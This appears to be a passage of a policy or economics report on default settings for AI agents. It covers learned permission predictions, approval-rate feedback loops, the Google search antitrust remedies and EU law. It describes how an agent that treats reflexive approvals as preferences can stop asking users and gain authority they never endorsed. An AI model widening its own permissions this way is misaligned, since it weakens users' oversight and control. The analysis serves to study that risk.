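In most of the cases so far, a company chose one default for all its customers. Software can also set a personalised default, which it chooses for one person using data about them. When an AI agent personalises the defaults for its own permissions, it helps determine how much work its user hands over to it.

### The case for personalised defaults

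A single default works badly when users want different things. Suppose that out of 100 users, 60 want an email assistant to ask before sending and 40 want it to send by itself. Any single default would give at least 40 people the wrong setting, and many of them would keep it. Software that correctly predicted the preferences of 85 users would give only 15 the wrong setting.

Active choice works when preferences vary, but it takes up everyone's time and can lead to mistakes when the subject is technical. Sunstein (2012), in *Impersonal Default Rules vs. Active Choices vs. Personalized Default Rules*, argues that personalised defaults could provide most of the benefits of active choice without the effort. He compares them to spouses ordering for each other in a restaurant. These defaults could be based on a person's own past choices or those of similar people, and could change daily or even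 hourly.

Smith, Goldstein and Johnson (2009), in *Smart Defaults*, give the example of airbags, which saved lives overall when installed in every new car but endangered children and small women. Newer systems therefore sense the occupant's weight to determine whether to activate. They also propose adaptive defaults, in which a person's earlier choices set the later ones. For example, a car buyer who picks a powerful engine might find sporty wheels already selected.

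Sunstein's support for defaults depends on people being able to opt out and on the choice architect being trustworthy. He also warns that people learn less about a subject when someone else's guess replaces their own choice. *Choosing Not to Choose* (Sunstein, 2014) reports that most people rejected having their purchases predicted from past choices and preferred to choose for themselves.

### Yeung's objection to steering that adapts

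In *‘Hypernudge’*, the legal scholar Yeung (2016) objects to choice architecture that continuously adapts to each person. A speed hump is the same for every driver, but Google Maps works out a new route when a driver ignores a direction. Yeung describes a loop in which software observes a person's behaviour, changes the options it displays, and observes again. The software also uses trends across the whole population, so one person's behaviour can influence what others see.

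She separates two complaints about this kind of steering. A company might use it for an illegitimate purpose, such as favouring a political candidate. Even if the purpose is good, steering that exploits people's cognitive weaknesses can amount to deception. In her view, notifying users and getting their consent doesn't solve either problem, because people don't read the terms and because agreeing to share data is different from agreeing to be deceived. She cites an estimate that reading every privacy policy a person encounters would take 244 hours a year.

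Yeung's paper is an argument and does not measure how strongly such systems influence people. Adapting to a person is also often helpful. For example, most drivers want a new route after a missed turn. But personalised defaults are harder for outsiders to check. When Microsoft raised its prices, the regulator could read the emails that millions of subscribers had received. If an agent gives each user different permissions and changes them every week, a regulator has no single default to examine.

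### When the agent influences its own permissions

An AI agent can gain authority from its user's responses, because each approval may become a reason to let it do more without asking. A satnav, by contrast, still only recommends routes, however often the driver follows them.

An AI system sets its own role most directly when it decides when to ask the user. In Claude Code's auto mode, which uses a second model as reviewer, "Claude makes permission decisions on your behalf", according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Salerno and colleagues describe Hedwig, a research system that uses developers' decisions and feedback to learn when a coding agent should ask for their input. It allows for preferences that differ between tasks or change over time.

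An agent can also remember approvals. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) contrasts permanent rules, such as "don't ask again", with preferences learned from a history of approvals. A learned preference can fade with time. It can also extend to similar actions that the user has never seen, which saves the user effort but makes it harder to know what they have permitted. It would help if users could inspect and correct what the agent has learned, but Michael and Roesner found that few of the research systems they surveyed let people edit or revoke earlier permissions. Most of the commercial agents they examined offered some continuing control.

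The options users are given also matter. According to *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for particular purposes, let users choose to "always share" their data but had no "never share" option. Users who didn't want to share their data therefore had to refuse every request.

### How well software can predict permissions

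In *PrivacySIM* (2026), Wu and colleagues tested whether software could predict which data people would let an agent use. Their 203 American participants imagined training a personal assistant in 2049. The assistant requested data for tasks such as booking travel or filing taxes. For each item, participants could answer "always share" or "never share", or they could say yes or no for now and be asked again next time.

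The researchers first asked about privacy attitudes to make participants more careful, and warned them that the assistant might request data it didn't need. They then combined a language model, which used each person's earlier answers and background, with a method that looked for people who had answered similarly.

| What the software had to go on | Share of requests it decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
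| No earlier permission answers from the person | All | 66.9% |
| Answers about 1 to 4 earlier tasks | All | 77.7% |
| All available earlier answers | All | 85.1% |
| All available earlier answers, confident predictions only | 25.9% | 94.4% |

Participants allowed 5,244 of the 7,563 requests in the test, so a rule that allowed every request would have been right 69.3% of the time. Without any earlier answers, the software was slightly less accurate than this rule. But the rule would also have shared everything that people wanted to keep private, while the software wrongly shared 15.2% of those items when it had all available answers.

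The test also left out the answers most relevant to delegation, those in which participants wanted the assistant to ask again. These made up about 55% of answers on average. Only "always" and "never" counted, so the software learned to predict yes or no in cases where people were willing to decide permanently. It did not learn to predict whether someone wanted to be asked, and an agent needs that prediction before it stops asking.

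The software's predictions were 85% accurate on average, but they were least accurate for people whose answers depended on the subject. One participant was generally willing to share data about health and travel but not finance or shopping, and the software predicted this person's answers correctly only 49% of the time, which is no better than chance.

Careful answers about an imaginary assistant probably reflect considered preferences better than hurried clicks do, but people still made mistakes. When they wrongly believed that a task required a piece of data, they shared it about 78% of the time. Software that learned from those answers could predict people's choices accurately and still share data they had no reason to give.

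### What an approval rate can't show

A deployed agent usually has only its users' clicks to learn from. Suppose a user approves a share a of permission prompts reflexively, without considering them, and would endorse a share q of the rest. The approval rate that the agent observes is

observed approval = a + (1 − a)q

The formula has two unknowns, so the approval rate can't determine either. Claude Code's 97% rate would fit every row of this table.

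| Approved reflexively (a) | Prompts considered, out of 1,000 | Refused | Endorsed share of considered prompts (q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 30 | 0.97 |
| 0.80 | 200 | 30 | 0.85 |
| 0.90 | 100 | 30 | 0.70 |
| 0.97 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

In the last row, the user objects to every action they stop to consider. This is unlikely, but the approval rate alone doesn't rule it out.

The value of q also may not apply to the prompts that the user didn't consider. If those prompts are similar to the others, then with a at 0.9 the user would have refused 270 of the 900 they approved reflexively, had they read them. But if people read mainly when something looks risky, the actions they approve reflexively will be safer, and they might have refused far fewer.

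A test with planted prompts can help estimate a. In Anthropic's experiment, 86.4% of testers approved a dangerous command. If customers approved the same share of ordinary prompts reflexively, q would be (0.97 − 0.864) / 0.136, or about 0.78. This is only a rough illustration, because some testers may have read the command without recognising the danger.

### How behaviour becomes the next default

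An agent that treats approvals as preferences can create a feedback loop. The default influences what the user does, the agent takes this behaviour to show what the user wants, and it sets the next default accordingly.

Suppose an agent stops asking about a type of action once the user has approved it 20 times in a row. Two users would each endorse 70% of these actions if they considered them. The one who reads every prompt has less than one chance in 1,000 of approving the first 20. The other approves 90% of prompts without reading them and considers the rest, so she has a 97% chance of approving each prompt and a 54% chance of approving all 20. The agent is far more likely to stop asking the user who rarely reads the prompts, even though both have the same preferences.

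Once the agent acts automatically, the user has no prompts to refuse. If it counts a lack of complaints as satisfaction, it will keep gathering evidence that she wants automatic action. It might also apply the same setting to similar users. And if she stopped reading the prompts because they were so frequent, the original default of asking helped produce the evidence that led the agent to stop asking.

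A high approval rate can lead a company to show users fewer prompts, even if it recognises that many approvals are reflexive. Anthropic interpreted its 97% approval rate as a sign that many users were clicking through, and cited this in support of automated review. A company that believed every approval was sincere could also decide to ask less, although that interpretation implies something very different about what users want.

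The loop can also make an agent too cautious. Wu and colleagues' software refused 87.5% of the requests for payment details that people would always have allowed. An agent that refused such requests without asking the user would get no evidence that the user would have agreed.

### Data that would break the loop

Wu and colleagues suggest that software make the decision if it is confident and ask the user if it is not. This saves effort, but the user never sees the cases where the software is confident and wrong. In their test, 5.6% of the confident predictions, or roughly 110 requests, were wrong.

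Occasional random prompts would reveal some of these mistakes. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions a day and asks about two of them at random, even when it is confident. After 20 working days, it has 40 answers. If the user refused 12, a 95% interval for the refusal rate runs from about 16% to 44%, which is inconsistent with a true rate of 3%. Users may also read two prompts a day more carefully than they would read 100, though some users could still approve them by habit.

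An agent can also ask the user directly what it may do before it starts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* gives the example "Should the agent be allowed to access files outside the project directory?" In his permissions experiment, Yan asked people whether they wanted an assistant to take a particular kind of action automatically, ask first or never take it. The option to ask first matters because someone may need an airport ride and still want to approve the booking.

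Asking people which option they prefer seems to work better than just telling them that a default exists. According to *Ethically Deployed Defaults*, people who know about a default still focus too much on reasons to keep it, but having them state a preference reduces its effect. However, a general answer given on the first day may not fit an unusual request a month later.

Later review can fill some of that gap. At the end of the week, the agent could show a sample of the actions it took without asking, and the user could mark the ones they would have wanted to approve. They would have more time than during the task and could see what had happened. A good result might make them forget that they would have wanted a say, so they should be asked whether the agent ought to have checked with them, not whether the action turned out well.

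### Honest error and the provider's interest

An agent might consult its user too rarely because it has misjudged what the user wants, or because its provider benefits when people hand over more work. The user may end up with the same setting either way, but the remedies differ. Better data can correct a misjudgment, but a provider that profits from the error has less reason to collect that data or act on it.

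The evidence for honest error is fairly good. Wu and colleagues' software made mistakes in both directions at similar rates, wrongly sharing 15.2% of what people wanted to withhold and wrongly withholding 14.8% of what they wanted to share. Companies can also choose defaults that hurt themselves. Smith and colleagues describe a car manufacturer whose website preselected the cheapest version of every option by mistake. Customers chose more expensive options when nothing was preselected, so the default left both them and the manufacturer worse off.

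The evidence about self-interest mostly concerns incentives. Smith and colleagues point out that a company's interests can diverge from its customers', and Yeung argues that Facebook designed features to keep people logged in so that they would see more advertising. But there appears to be no public evidence that a provider has tuned an agent's permission predictions to increase use. Wu and colleagues assume that the software making the predictions is trustworthy, so their results can't show whether this has happened.

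OpenAI's custom GPTs had no "never share" option, which made it easier to continue sharing data than to refuse, but the omission alone doesn't establish the designers' motive. They may have wanted more sharing, or they may have worried that people would permanently block data and then wonder why a feature had stopped working.

Comparing the two kinds of error would be more informative. Suppose random prompts showed that an agent acted without permission in 20% of the cases where users wanted to be asked, but asked unnecessarily in only 2% of the cases where they didn't. The provider could still have chosen this balance in good faith because users complain more about interruptions than about unwanted actions. The evidence of self-interest would be much stronger if the provider knew about the imbalance, had evidence that users disliked it and kept it because it increased use. Outsiders would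 need the provider's internal tests and records of its decisions to tell which explanation was right, because the agent would behave the same way in either case.

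## Who sets the defaults

Several organisations can influence how much is delegated to an AI system before the user makes any choice. An email assistant might use one company's model inside another company's app, on a third company's phone, under settings that an employer controls. Each can set defaults that delegate more or less to the assistant, and some can stop the user from changing them.

### Who can override whom

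| Who | What they can set | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How readily the model acts, asks or refuses | Application companies, as far as the model's training allows |
| Maker of an operating system or browser | Which assistant a button or voice command opens, and what it can access | Administrators and users, if the maker gives them a setting |
| Application company | Whether a feature starts on, and which actions need approval | Administrators and users, if the company gives them a setting |
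| Employer's administrator | Which features and permissions staff have | Staff, if the administrator leaves them a choice |
| Regulator or court | Which defaults and contracts are lawful | Higher courts and legislators |
| User | Their own settings | Anyone above who locks or removes a setting |

Users can often choose less delegation than they were given, but not always more. If an administrator disables automatic sending, an employee can't turn it back on. If the application company never built an approval step, neither the administrator nor the employee can add one, and they can only stop using the assistant. The owner of a messaging service has similar power over other companies, because it can build in its own assistant and decide whether to allow rival ones.

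The model vendor's influence is the hardest to see. *Behavioural feasible set* distinguishes the vendor, which trains the model, from the organisation that writes its instructions and the user who asks the questions. Instructions can move a model's recommendations only within limits set by its training. The paper compared Meta's Llama model before and after the training that gives a model its vendor's values. After that training, the model was much less able to change its recommendation when the circumstances gave it good reason to. By the paper's measure, reversing a recommendation that a model gives 99% of the time takes about three times as large a shift as reversing one it gives 90% of the time.

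Those tests covered business recommendations, not permissions, but a developer could also train a model to check with the user before sending anything, or to finish the job without asking. An application company might then have trouble overriding that behaviour with instructions. An organisation that trains its own model avoids this problem, though few users are in that position.

Whoever sets a default usually also designs the process for opting out, and Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar point out that businesses can make that process laborious. The Amazon Prime settlement shows that regulators can step in, but they tend to do so years after the design has had its effect.

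### Why the default-setter's motives matter

How useful a default is as advice depends on what the default-setter knows and what it wants. Altmann, Falk and Grunewald (2013), in *Incentives and Information as Driving Forces of Default Effects*, put this into a model in which the default-setter's payoff is

U_P = μU_A + b

Here U_A is the chooser's payoff, b is the default-setter's private gain from the choice, and μ is the weight the default-setter gives to the chooser's interests.

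Suppose an email company has researched whether automatic sending suits its users. The feature is worth 2 to users if it suits them and −2 if it doesn't, and the company earns 3 if they use it. The company also values users' payoff, with weight μ. With μ = 1, the company gains 5 from turning the feature on if it suits users and 1 if it doesn't, so it turns the feature on either way, and users can't infer from the default what the company found. With μ = 2, the company gains 7 if the feature suits users and loses 1 if it doesn't, so it turns the feature on only if it suits users, who can then safely follow the default.

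A default that goes against the company's own interest is better evidence of what is good for users than one that serves it. If a company that earns money from automatic sending leaves it off by default, it probably has a reason to think users are better off without it. If the company turns it on, users can't tell whether it did so for their benefit or for the revenue.

Altmann and his co-authors tested the model with 288 participants, mostly students. In each of 50 rounds, one participant saw two or five cards from a set of nine and guessed whether the set contained more red or more black cards. Another participant received a hint that was right 80% of the time and chose which answer would be the default. The guesser always earned money for a correct answer. Some default-setters also earned money when the guesser was correct, while others earned it only if the guesser answered "red". In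 a mixed condition, guessers had an even chance of facing either kind of default-setter and didn't know which.

The last column of the table is calculated from the experiment's design. It shows the share of guessers who would have chosen the default answer if they had ignored the default and relied on their cards.

| Default-setter's interests | Defaults that matched the hint | Guessers who accepted the default | Expected if guessers ignored it |
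|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the guesser's | 98% | 90% | 62% |
| Mixed | 75% | 74% | 56% |
| Conflicting | 56% | 58% | 52% |

The default therefore moved about 28% of answers when interests agreed but only about 6% when they conflicted. People discount defaults from interested parties, and in this experiment they discounted them by close to the right amount. But people with middling information too often followed default-setters whose interests conflicted with theirs, and earned less as a result. Well-informed people almost always rejected a default that contradicted their cards.

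The published version of the research (Altmann, Falk and Grunewald, 2025) adds a representative survey, in which consumers commonly saw defaults as strategic, and an experiment, in which people were more likely to follow a default than equally informative advice. Some of a default's influence must therefore come from something other than the information in it, so suspicion of the company may not remove all of that influence.

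Software users are also in a worse position than the guessers in the first experiment, who saw the right answer after every round and knew either how the default-setter earned money or, in the mixed condition, the odds of facing each kind of default-setter. A user may not know whether a company gains from more delegation. A company that charges for each task an agent completes earns more when the agent does more. With a flat monthly fee, heavy use raises the company's computing costs, though it may still want customers to become dependent on the product. A user whose assistant has been sending replies for a year may also never find out which ones they would have wanted to stop.

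Telling people why a company chose a default does not seem to protect them much. Steffel, Williams and Pogacar found that disclosure changed how fair people thought the default was, but not how much it influenced them. Disclosure can even make a default stronger. In the three experiments in *Transparency Effects on Policy Compliance*, fewer people opted out when the default-setter volunteered the information, perhaps because they saw openness as a sign of sincerity. An honest company can benefit from this without harming anyone, but a company that discloses its aim can also benefit when its default is bad for its customers.

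### What search defaults show

Web search is the best-measured case of companies competing for a default. According to the US Department of Justice, Google handled about 90% of American search queries for years. It paid Apple, browser developers and others about $26 billion a year to make it the default search engine. Under these deals the device maker sets the default, but its choice reflects both the quality of the search engine and the size of the payment, and users can't tell how much each contributed.

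In August 2024, a federal court ruled that Google had unlawfully maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements that appear with it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief*, the court considered Google's contracts exclusive in practice, even where they did not formally require exclusivity.

The ruling left open how many people would use another search engine if the default were different. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues studied this in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2026) with 2,354 American desktop computer users. A browser extension recorded participants' searches for up to two months after the experiment began. At the start, 96% of participants mainly used Google, and the researchers wanted to know whether this was because of inattention, the effort of switching, or beliefs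 about quality.

Researchers asked one group of people to choose a default search engine and helped them set it. Only 1.2% of Google users in this group switched to Microsoft's Bing. If Google users had stayed only because switching was a nuisance or they had never thought about it, many more should have switched.

A second group was offered money, usually $10, to use Bing for two weeks and then had to choose a search engine without payment. Of the Google users offered $10, 58% accepted, and 33% of those kept Bing. About 19% of the people offered $10 therefore chose Bing after trying it, compared with 1.2% of those who had to choose without a trial. Two-thirds of the people who stayed said Bing was better than they had expected. But 57% said they had got used to it, and Bing was their current search engine when they made the choice, so some of the difference may be due to habit rather than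 a better-informed view of its quality.

Members of the third group were offered $10 to switch to Bing for two days, and 81% of the Google users did so. They got no further instructions, and two months later 46% of those who had switched were still using Bing. Of the people who stayed, 38% said they preferred it and 42% said they had forgotten to change back or were too lazy to, so inertia kept about as many people on Bing as preference did.

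The researchers used these results to build a model of the American desktop market, in which about a third of users are persistently inattentive and switching takes negligible effort. It predicts how different policies would affect Bing's 11% market share.

| Policy | Predicted effect on market shares | Predicted effect on users |
|---|---|---|
| Choice screen when people install Chrome | Bing gains 1.3 percentage points | Small benefit |
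| Bing as the default on every browser | Bing gains 39 points | Average loss of $73 a year |
| Bing as the default at first, then a choice screen | Google loses 15 points | Almost no change |
| Google shares its search data with Bing | Almost no change | Almost no change |

The loss in the second row is large because many inattentive people would be stuck with Bing despite strongly preferring Google. A regulator that misjudges what people want can therefore do as much harm by changing a default as a company can.

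The sample came from an online survey panel and was richer and better educated than the American public. The study did not cover phones, where switching may be harder, and the data-sharing estimate rests on strong assumptions. Microsoft provided data, three of the five researchers had previously worked at Microsoft Research, and a fourth had done litigation consulting for Google. Random assignment makes the main comparisons credible despite these ties.

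The most useful finding for AI is that asking people to choose may change little if they know only one of the options. Someone who has always used one assistant will probably choose it again from a list of five. The same could be true of degrees of delegation. A user who has always approved every email has no experience of automatic sending, and one who has used automatic sending for a year may have forgotten what approving emails was like. However, although a two-week trial of Bing does no lasting harm, two weeks of automatic sending could put dozens of unwanted messages in other people's inboxes.

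### The Google remedies and AI assistants

The US government sued Google in October 2020, before ChatGPT existed. By the time the court decided on remedies in 2025, chatbots had begun competing with search engines. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) states that the remedies became as much about keeping Google from extending its dominance to generative AI as about competition in search.

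The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), entered on 5 December, applies to devices sold in the United States. Google can still pay to be the default, but under these conditions:

- **One year at a time:** Any agreement that pays for the placement of Google's search, browser or AI products must end within a year.
- **No bundling:** Google can't make a phone maker carry its AI products in return for a licence to its app store, or make payment for one placement depend on another.
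- **Room for rivals:** Google can't pay phone makers or mobile networks to keep competing AI products off their devices.
- **Separate deals with Apple:** Payment for a default in one Apple feature, such as Safari or Siri, can't depend on Google also being the default in another. Apple must be free to promote competing search and AI products.

Bloomberg's *Google Must Limit Default Contracts to One Year, Judge Rules* (2025) reports that yearly renegotiation should give rivals, especially AI companies, a chance to compete for default positions. The lawyer Badini writes in *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google* (2025) that the remedies framework lasts six years.

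The court rejected a complete ban on payments because it expected a ban to harm third parties. It also declined to require choice screens or make Google sell Chrome. Allcott and colleagues' results suggest that choice screens would have made little difference on desktop computers, and that the data sharing the court did order would not move many users to Bing. The one-year limit could matter more, because it gives a phone maker a yearly chance to switch everyone to another product. But Apple and the others still have a reason to accept the highest bid, so a rival with a better assistant and less money could lose every year.

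The judgment covers an AI product only if one of its main functions is answering questions on a wide variety of topics using a broad range of public information. It therefore covers a general chatbot such as Gemini, but not a tool that only drafts replies in Gmail. The government had proposed covering anything that included generative AI. The judge found this far too broad because it would have covered AI functions in Google's photo, email and file-storage products that have nothing to do with search.

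The remedies also concern whose assistant is the default, not how much that assistant does. If a phone maker replaced an assistant that asks before sending messages with a rival that sends them automatically, the change could satisfy every condition in the judgment and still increase delegation for millions of people. The opposite replacement could reduce it.

### The appeals

The remedies took effect on 3 February 2026, and Google appealed in May. MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling* (2026) quotes Google's argument that it won "fair and square" and that there is no evidence its customers would have chosen a rival without the contracts. Google wants the appeals court to throw out the whole ruling. It also argues that AI companies such as OpenAI shouldn't receive its data in any case, because their products did not exist in the period the lawsuit covered and are succeeding without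 its help.

The field experiment partly supports Google, since most users did prefer its search engine, some of them strongly. But it also shows that the preferences of people who have never tried the alternative are a poor guide to what they would choose after trying it. Paying for the default position keeps many people from trying the alternative.

The US government and the states have cross-appealed, asking the court to consider banning the payments after all, Perlman reported in July (2026, *Enforcers Defend Google Search Win, Seek Payment Ban*). The states argue that Google would otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults" with its earlier unlawful gains (Dreid, 2026, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). The appeals court will hear arguments in January 2027 (Perlman, 2026, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*).

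The data-sharing remedies are behind schedule. At a hearing on 30 October, the judge said he was concerned about how long the preparations were taking (Koenig, 2026, *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*). The technical committee that oversees the remedies has since told him that Google can feasibly provide search results to AI companies. The committee thinks this is possible while blocking "grounding", in which an AI model bases its own answers on the results (Koenig, 2026, *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results*).

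### Legal limits on defaults in Europe

Antitrust law deals with how companies obtain a default position. European data protection and AI laws apply more directly to what a product does by default, but neither sets a general limit on delegation.

Article 25 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to process, by default, only the personal data necessary for each specific purpose. This applies to how much data they collect, what they do with it, how long they keep it and who can see it. An email assistant that needs only today's messages therefore shouldn't read ten years of archives by default.

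Data minimisation can make an assistant less intrusive, but the rule is much less help in deciding what the assistant should do without approval with a message it is allowed to read. An assistant that drafts a reply for approval can use exactly the same data as one that sends the reply itself.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A switch that is on by default would rarely meet all these conditions, even if it led millions of people to delegate more than they wanted, because the loss to each of them might be small and a visible switch is hard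 to call deceptive. The ban would more plausibly cover an agent that lied to its user about what would happen if they kept approving actions by hand, provided that significant harm was likely.

Article 14 of the same law requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. The people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to the tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article doesn't apply to most email and shopping assistants because they aren't classed as high-risk.

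Even for high-risk systems, the article mostly requires that people be able to intervene, not that they approve each decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where at least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. An employer could probably comply while letting software rank every applicant automatically, as long as the staff overseeing it had the training and authority to reject a ranking, even if they rarely did.

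## Telling considered preference from the effect of a default

Suppose an email assistant can send replies without approval. One user leaves automatic sending on when it is on by default (opt-out), but would have left it off if it had been off by default (opt-in). Economists usually infer what people want from what they choose, an approach called revealed preference. This approach implies that she prefers automatic sending under one default and approving replies under the other. Only the default differs between the two cases, so neither choice alone shows her considered preference.

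### Choices that hold under either default

In 2009, the economists Bernheim and Rangel proposed drawing conclusions only from choices that a person makes consistently. If a user would choose to send replies automatically whether that setting is on or off by default, she prefers automatic sending. If her choice depends on the default, an analyst should conclude nothing from it without separate evidence that people choose what they most prefer under one of the two defaults.

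Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, point out two difficulties with inferring preferences from people who choose the same option whatever the default. Researchers usually observe each person under only one default, so they can't tell who these people are. The approach also yields no information about the people whose behaviour the default changes, and these are the people a company or regulator most needs to understand when choosing a default.

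Their own method deals with the first difficulty by comparing groups. Let A be the share of users who delegate under opt-in and B the share who delegate under opt-out. Users who delegate under opt-in had to turn the feature on, so they would presumably also have kept it under opt-out. Users who don't delegate under opt-out had to turn it off, so they would presumably also have left it off under opt-in. Among people who choose the same thing either way, the share who prefer delegation is therefore

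A / (A + 1 − B)

The rest of the population, B − A, are passive choosers. With A at 30% and B at 70%, they make up 40% of people, and the formula gives 50%. The switching-cost model produced the same shares with k = 4. Half of all users in that example were better off delegating, so the estimate is also right for its passive choosers.

The formula depends on four assumptions: the default doesn't change what people prefer; the two groups are alike, which random assignment makes likely; people who choose the same option under both defaults prefer that option; and nobody picks an option just because it isn't the default.

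AI settings could violate several of these assumptions. Months of automatic sending may change how someone feels about it, much as saving by default seems to have changed some Roshan employees' later choices. The formula would also count as a real preference an uninformed opt-out, such as one prompted by an alarming news story, because the user would reject the assistant under either default. Goldin and Reck acknowledge that their method removes the effect of the default but no other bias.

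Defiance is less of a problem, because people who defy the default pull the estimate towards 50%. An estimate above 50% is therefore, if anything, too low for the consistent group. Suppose that 36 of every 100 users always delegate, 12 never do, 6 always reject the default and the rest follow it. Then A is 42% and B is 82%, and the formula gives 70%, but the true figure for consistent users is 75%.

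Goldin and Reck tried the method on a modified sample from the company where Madrian and Shea had studied automatic enrolment. In this sample, 49.1% of employees joined the pension plan under opt-in and 85.9% under opt-out. About 63% would therefore have made the same choice under either default, and 77.7% of those preferred to be in the plan.

### Estimating what passive choosers want

Without further assumptions about passive choosers, the share of all employees who prefer the plan could be anywhere from 49.1%, if no passive chooser prefers it, to 85.9%, if they all do. For the email assistant with A at 30% and B at 70%, the range is 30% to 70%. If some users might be defying the default, those two figures don't rule out any share.

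Assuming that passive choosers want the same things as everyone else can produce a badly wrong estimate. Suppose half of users favour delegation, and 40% of them would act to turn it on, but only 20% of opponents would act to turn it off. Then 20% of users delegate when it is off by default (A), and 90% do when it is on by default (B). The formula puts support at 67%, although the true figure is 50%.

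The estimated odds in favour of delegation equal the true odds multiplied by how much more likely supporters are to act than opponents. Here the true odds are 1 to 1 and supporters are twice as likely to act, so the estimated odds are 2 to 1. If opponents were twice as likely to act, the same A and B would mean that 80% of users favoured delegation. Both situations are plausible for AI products. People who want an assistant to do more may know its menus better, while people who object may be more determined to find the switch.

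The estimate can be wrong even if switching takes everyone the same effort. In the switching-cost model, if v is spread evenly from −6 to 14, 70% of users would gain from delegating. If k is 4, half of users delegate under opt-in and 90% under opt-out, so the formula gives 83% instead of 70%. Supporters are more likely than opponents to switch because many of them would gain a lot, while no opponent would lose more than 6.

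In the pension data, too, better-paid employees were more likely to make the same choice whatever the default, and also more likely to prefer the plan. Goldin and Reck therefore assumed that passive employees preferred the plan at the same rate as consistent employees of the same pay group, age group, sex and race. By this method, 71% of passive employees and 75% of all employees preferred to be in the plan. The figures fell to 56% and 69% in a second model, which assumed that only the amount at stake determined who acted within each of these groups.

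A majority preferred the plan under either assumption. The estimates also fit employees' circumstances. Groups whose members often left within two years, before they could keep the employer's contributions, were less likely to prefer enrolment. This makes it less likely that the estimates reflected only confusion or haste.

Researchers can also learn about passive choosers by making a setting easier to change for a random half of users. In the example where A is 20% and B is 90%, suppose that 60% of supporters and 60% of opponents would act if the switch took one click. A would rise to 30% and B would fall to 70%, so the formula's estimate would fall from 67% to 50%, a sign that the first estimate was too high. Per 100 users, the easier switch would lead 10 more to choose delegation and 20 more to reject it, so only a third of the people it affected wanted to delegate. The 40% of users who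 would still be passive could have different preferences again.

Some passive choosers may have no preference. Goldin and Reck note that anyone who believes this can limit the analysis to the consistent group. This view is reasonable for users who have never thought about whether an assistant should send their email, but harder to accept for users who would have a clear opinion if asked.

### Whether switching costs are real or mistaken

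Even a company that knew what every user wanted might not know which default was best. People who stay with a default behave as if switching would make them worse off by k, but that loss may be real or mistaken. Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity*, use π for the share of k that is a real loss, so someone who switches loses πk.

If a user stays because changing the setting really would take that much time and thought, π is 1. If she never noticed the setting, π is 0, because the trouble of switching had nothing to do with her staying. Someone who overestimates the trouble has a π between 0 and 1. For a present-biased person who foresees her own delays, π equals β, which was 0.7 in the earlier example of procrastination.

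The table uses the earlier example, in which v runs from −6 to 14 and k is 4. It gives the average benefit per user, which is the net gain from delegation minus the real part of any switching cost.

| Design | Users who must act | Average benefit if π = 0 | Average benefit if π = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | 50% | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Opt-out | 10% | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| Active choice | 100% | 4.9 | 0.9 |

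If the costs are wholly mistaken, active choice is best because everyone gets the setting they want and nobody loses anything by choosing. Opt-in and opt-out then tie because the passive choosers' possible gains and losses from delegation cancel out. If the costs are wholly real, active choice is worst, and the best default is the one that the fewest people switch away from. In this example, active choice is best only when π is below about 11%. The calculation assumes that answering a compulsory question takes as much effort as changing a setting. A clear question during setup would probably take less effort, which would make active choice more attractive.

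Goldin and Reck prove a more general version of this result. Forcing a choice is the best policy when π is low enough for everyone, and the worst when it is high enough. In their pension data, the threshold was 8% of the apparent switching cost, or about $160 for the median employee, which implies that the median employee acted as if leaving the default cost roughly $2,000. Few people would say that filling in a pension form is $2,000 worth of trouble, but $160 is more plausible. Goldin and Reck doubt that any convincing test could measure π directly.

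An earlier study, *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans* (Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov, 2015), is more reassuring. It compared models in which pension defaults work through switching costs, procrastination, inattention or anchoring (a pull towards whatever number people see first), and found that the best default contribution rate was much the same in most of them. Goldin and Reck's explanation is that the reason defaults affect people matters a great deal when an employer can also require everyone to choose, but much less when the only question is which rate to make the default.

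Some employers have done that. In *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, Carroll, Choi and colleagues (2009) studied the company mentioned earlier, where more new staff joined the plan early on when they had a deadline for choosing a contribution rate than under opt-in. The requirement was mild, since employees had 30 days to return a form and the company treated the roughly 5% who didn't as not enrolled.

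The deadline doesn't seem to have produced careless choices. Employees who had to choose in their first month picked rates close to those that similar employees had reached after 30 months of opt-in, and the rates were no more erratic. This is some evidence that a compulsory choice can reveal what people would settle on given more time. The company also changed other features of the plan when it later switched to opt-in. But Carroll and colleagues think those changes made joining more attractive, so the deadline's real effect may have been larger.

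In their model, active choice is best when people procrastinate a lot and want different things. A default in the middle of the range of preferences is best when people want similar things and procrastinate little. When people procrastinate little but want very different things, the best default may suit people at one end of the range and be so unsuitable for those at the other end that they opt out at once.

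This last result is surprising, but it follows from procrastination. A slightly unsuitable default can do more harm than a terrible one, because people keep putting off changing the slightly unsuitable one. A user who hates automatic sending will turn it off on the first day, while one who is a little uneasy about it may leave it on for a year.

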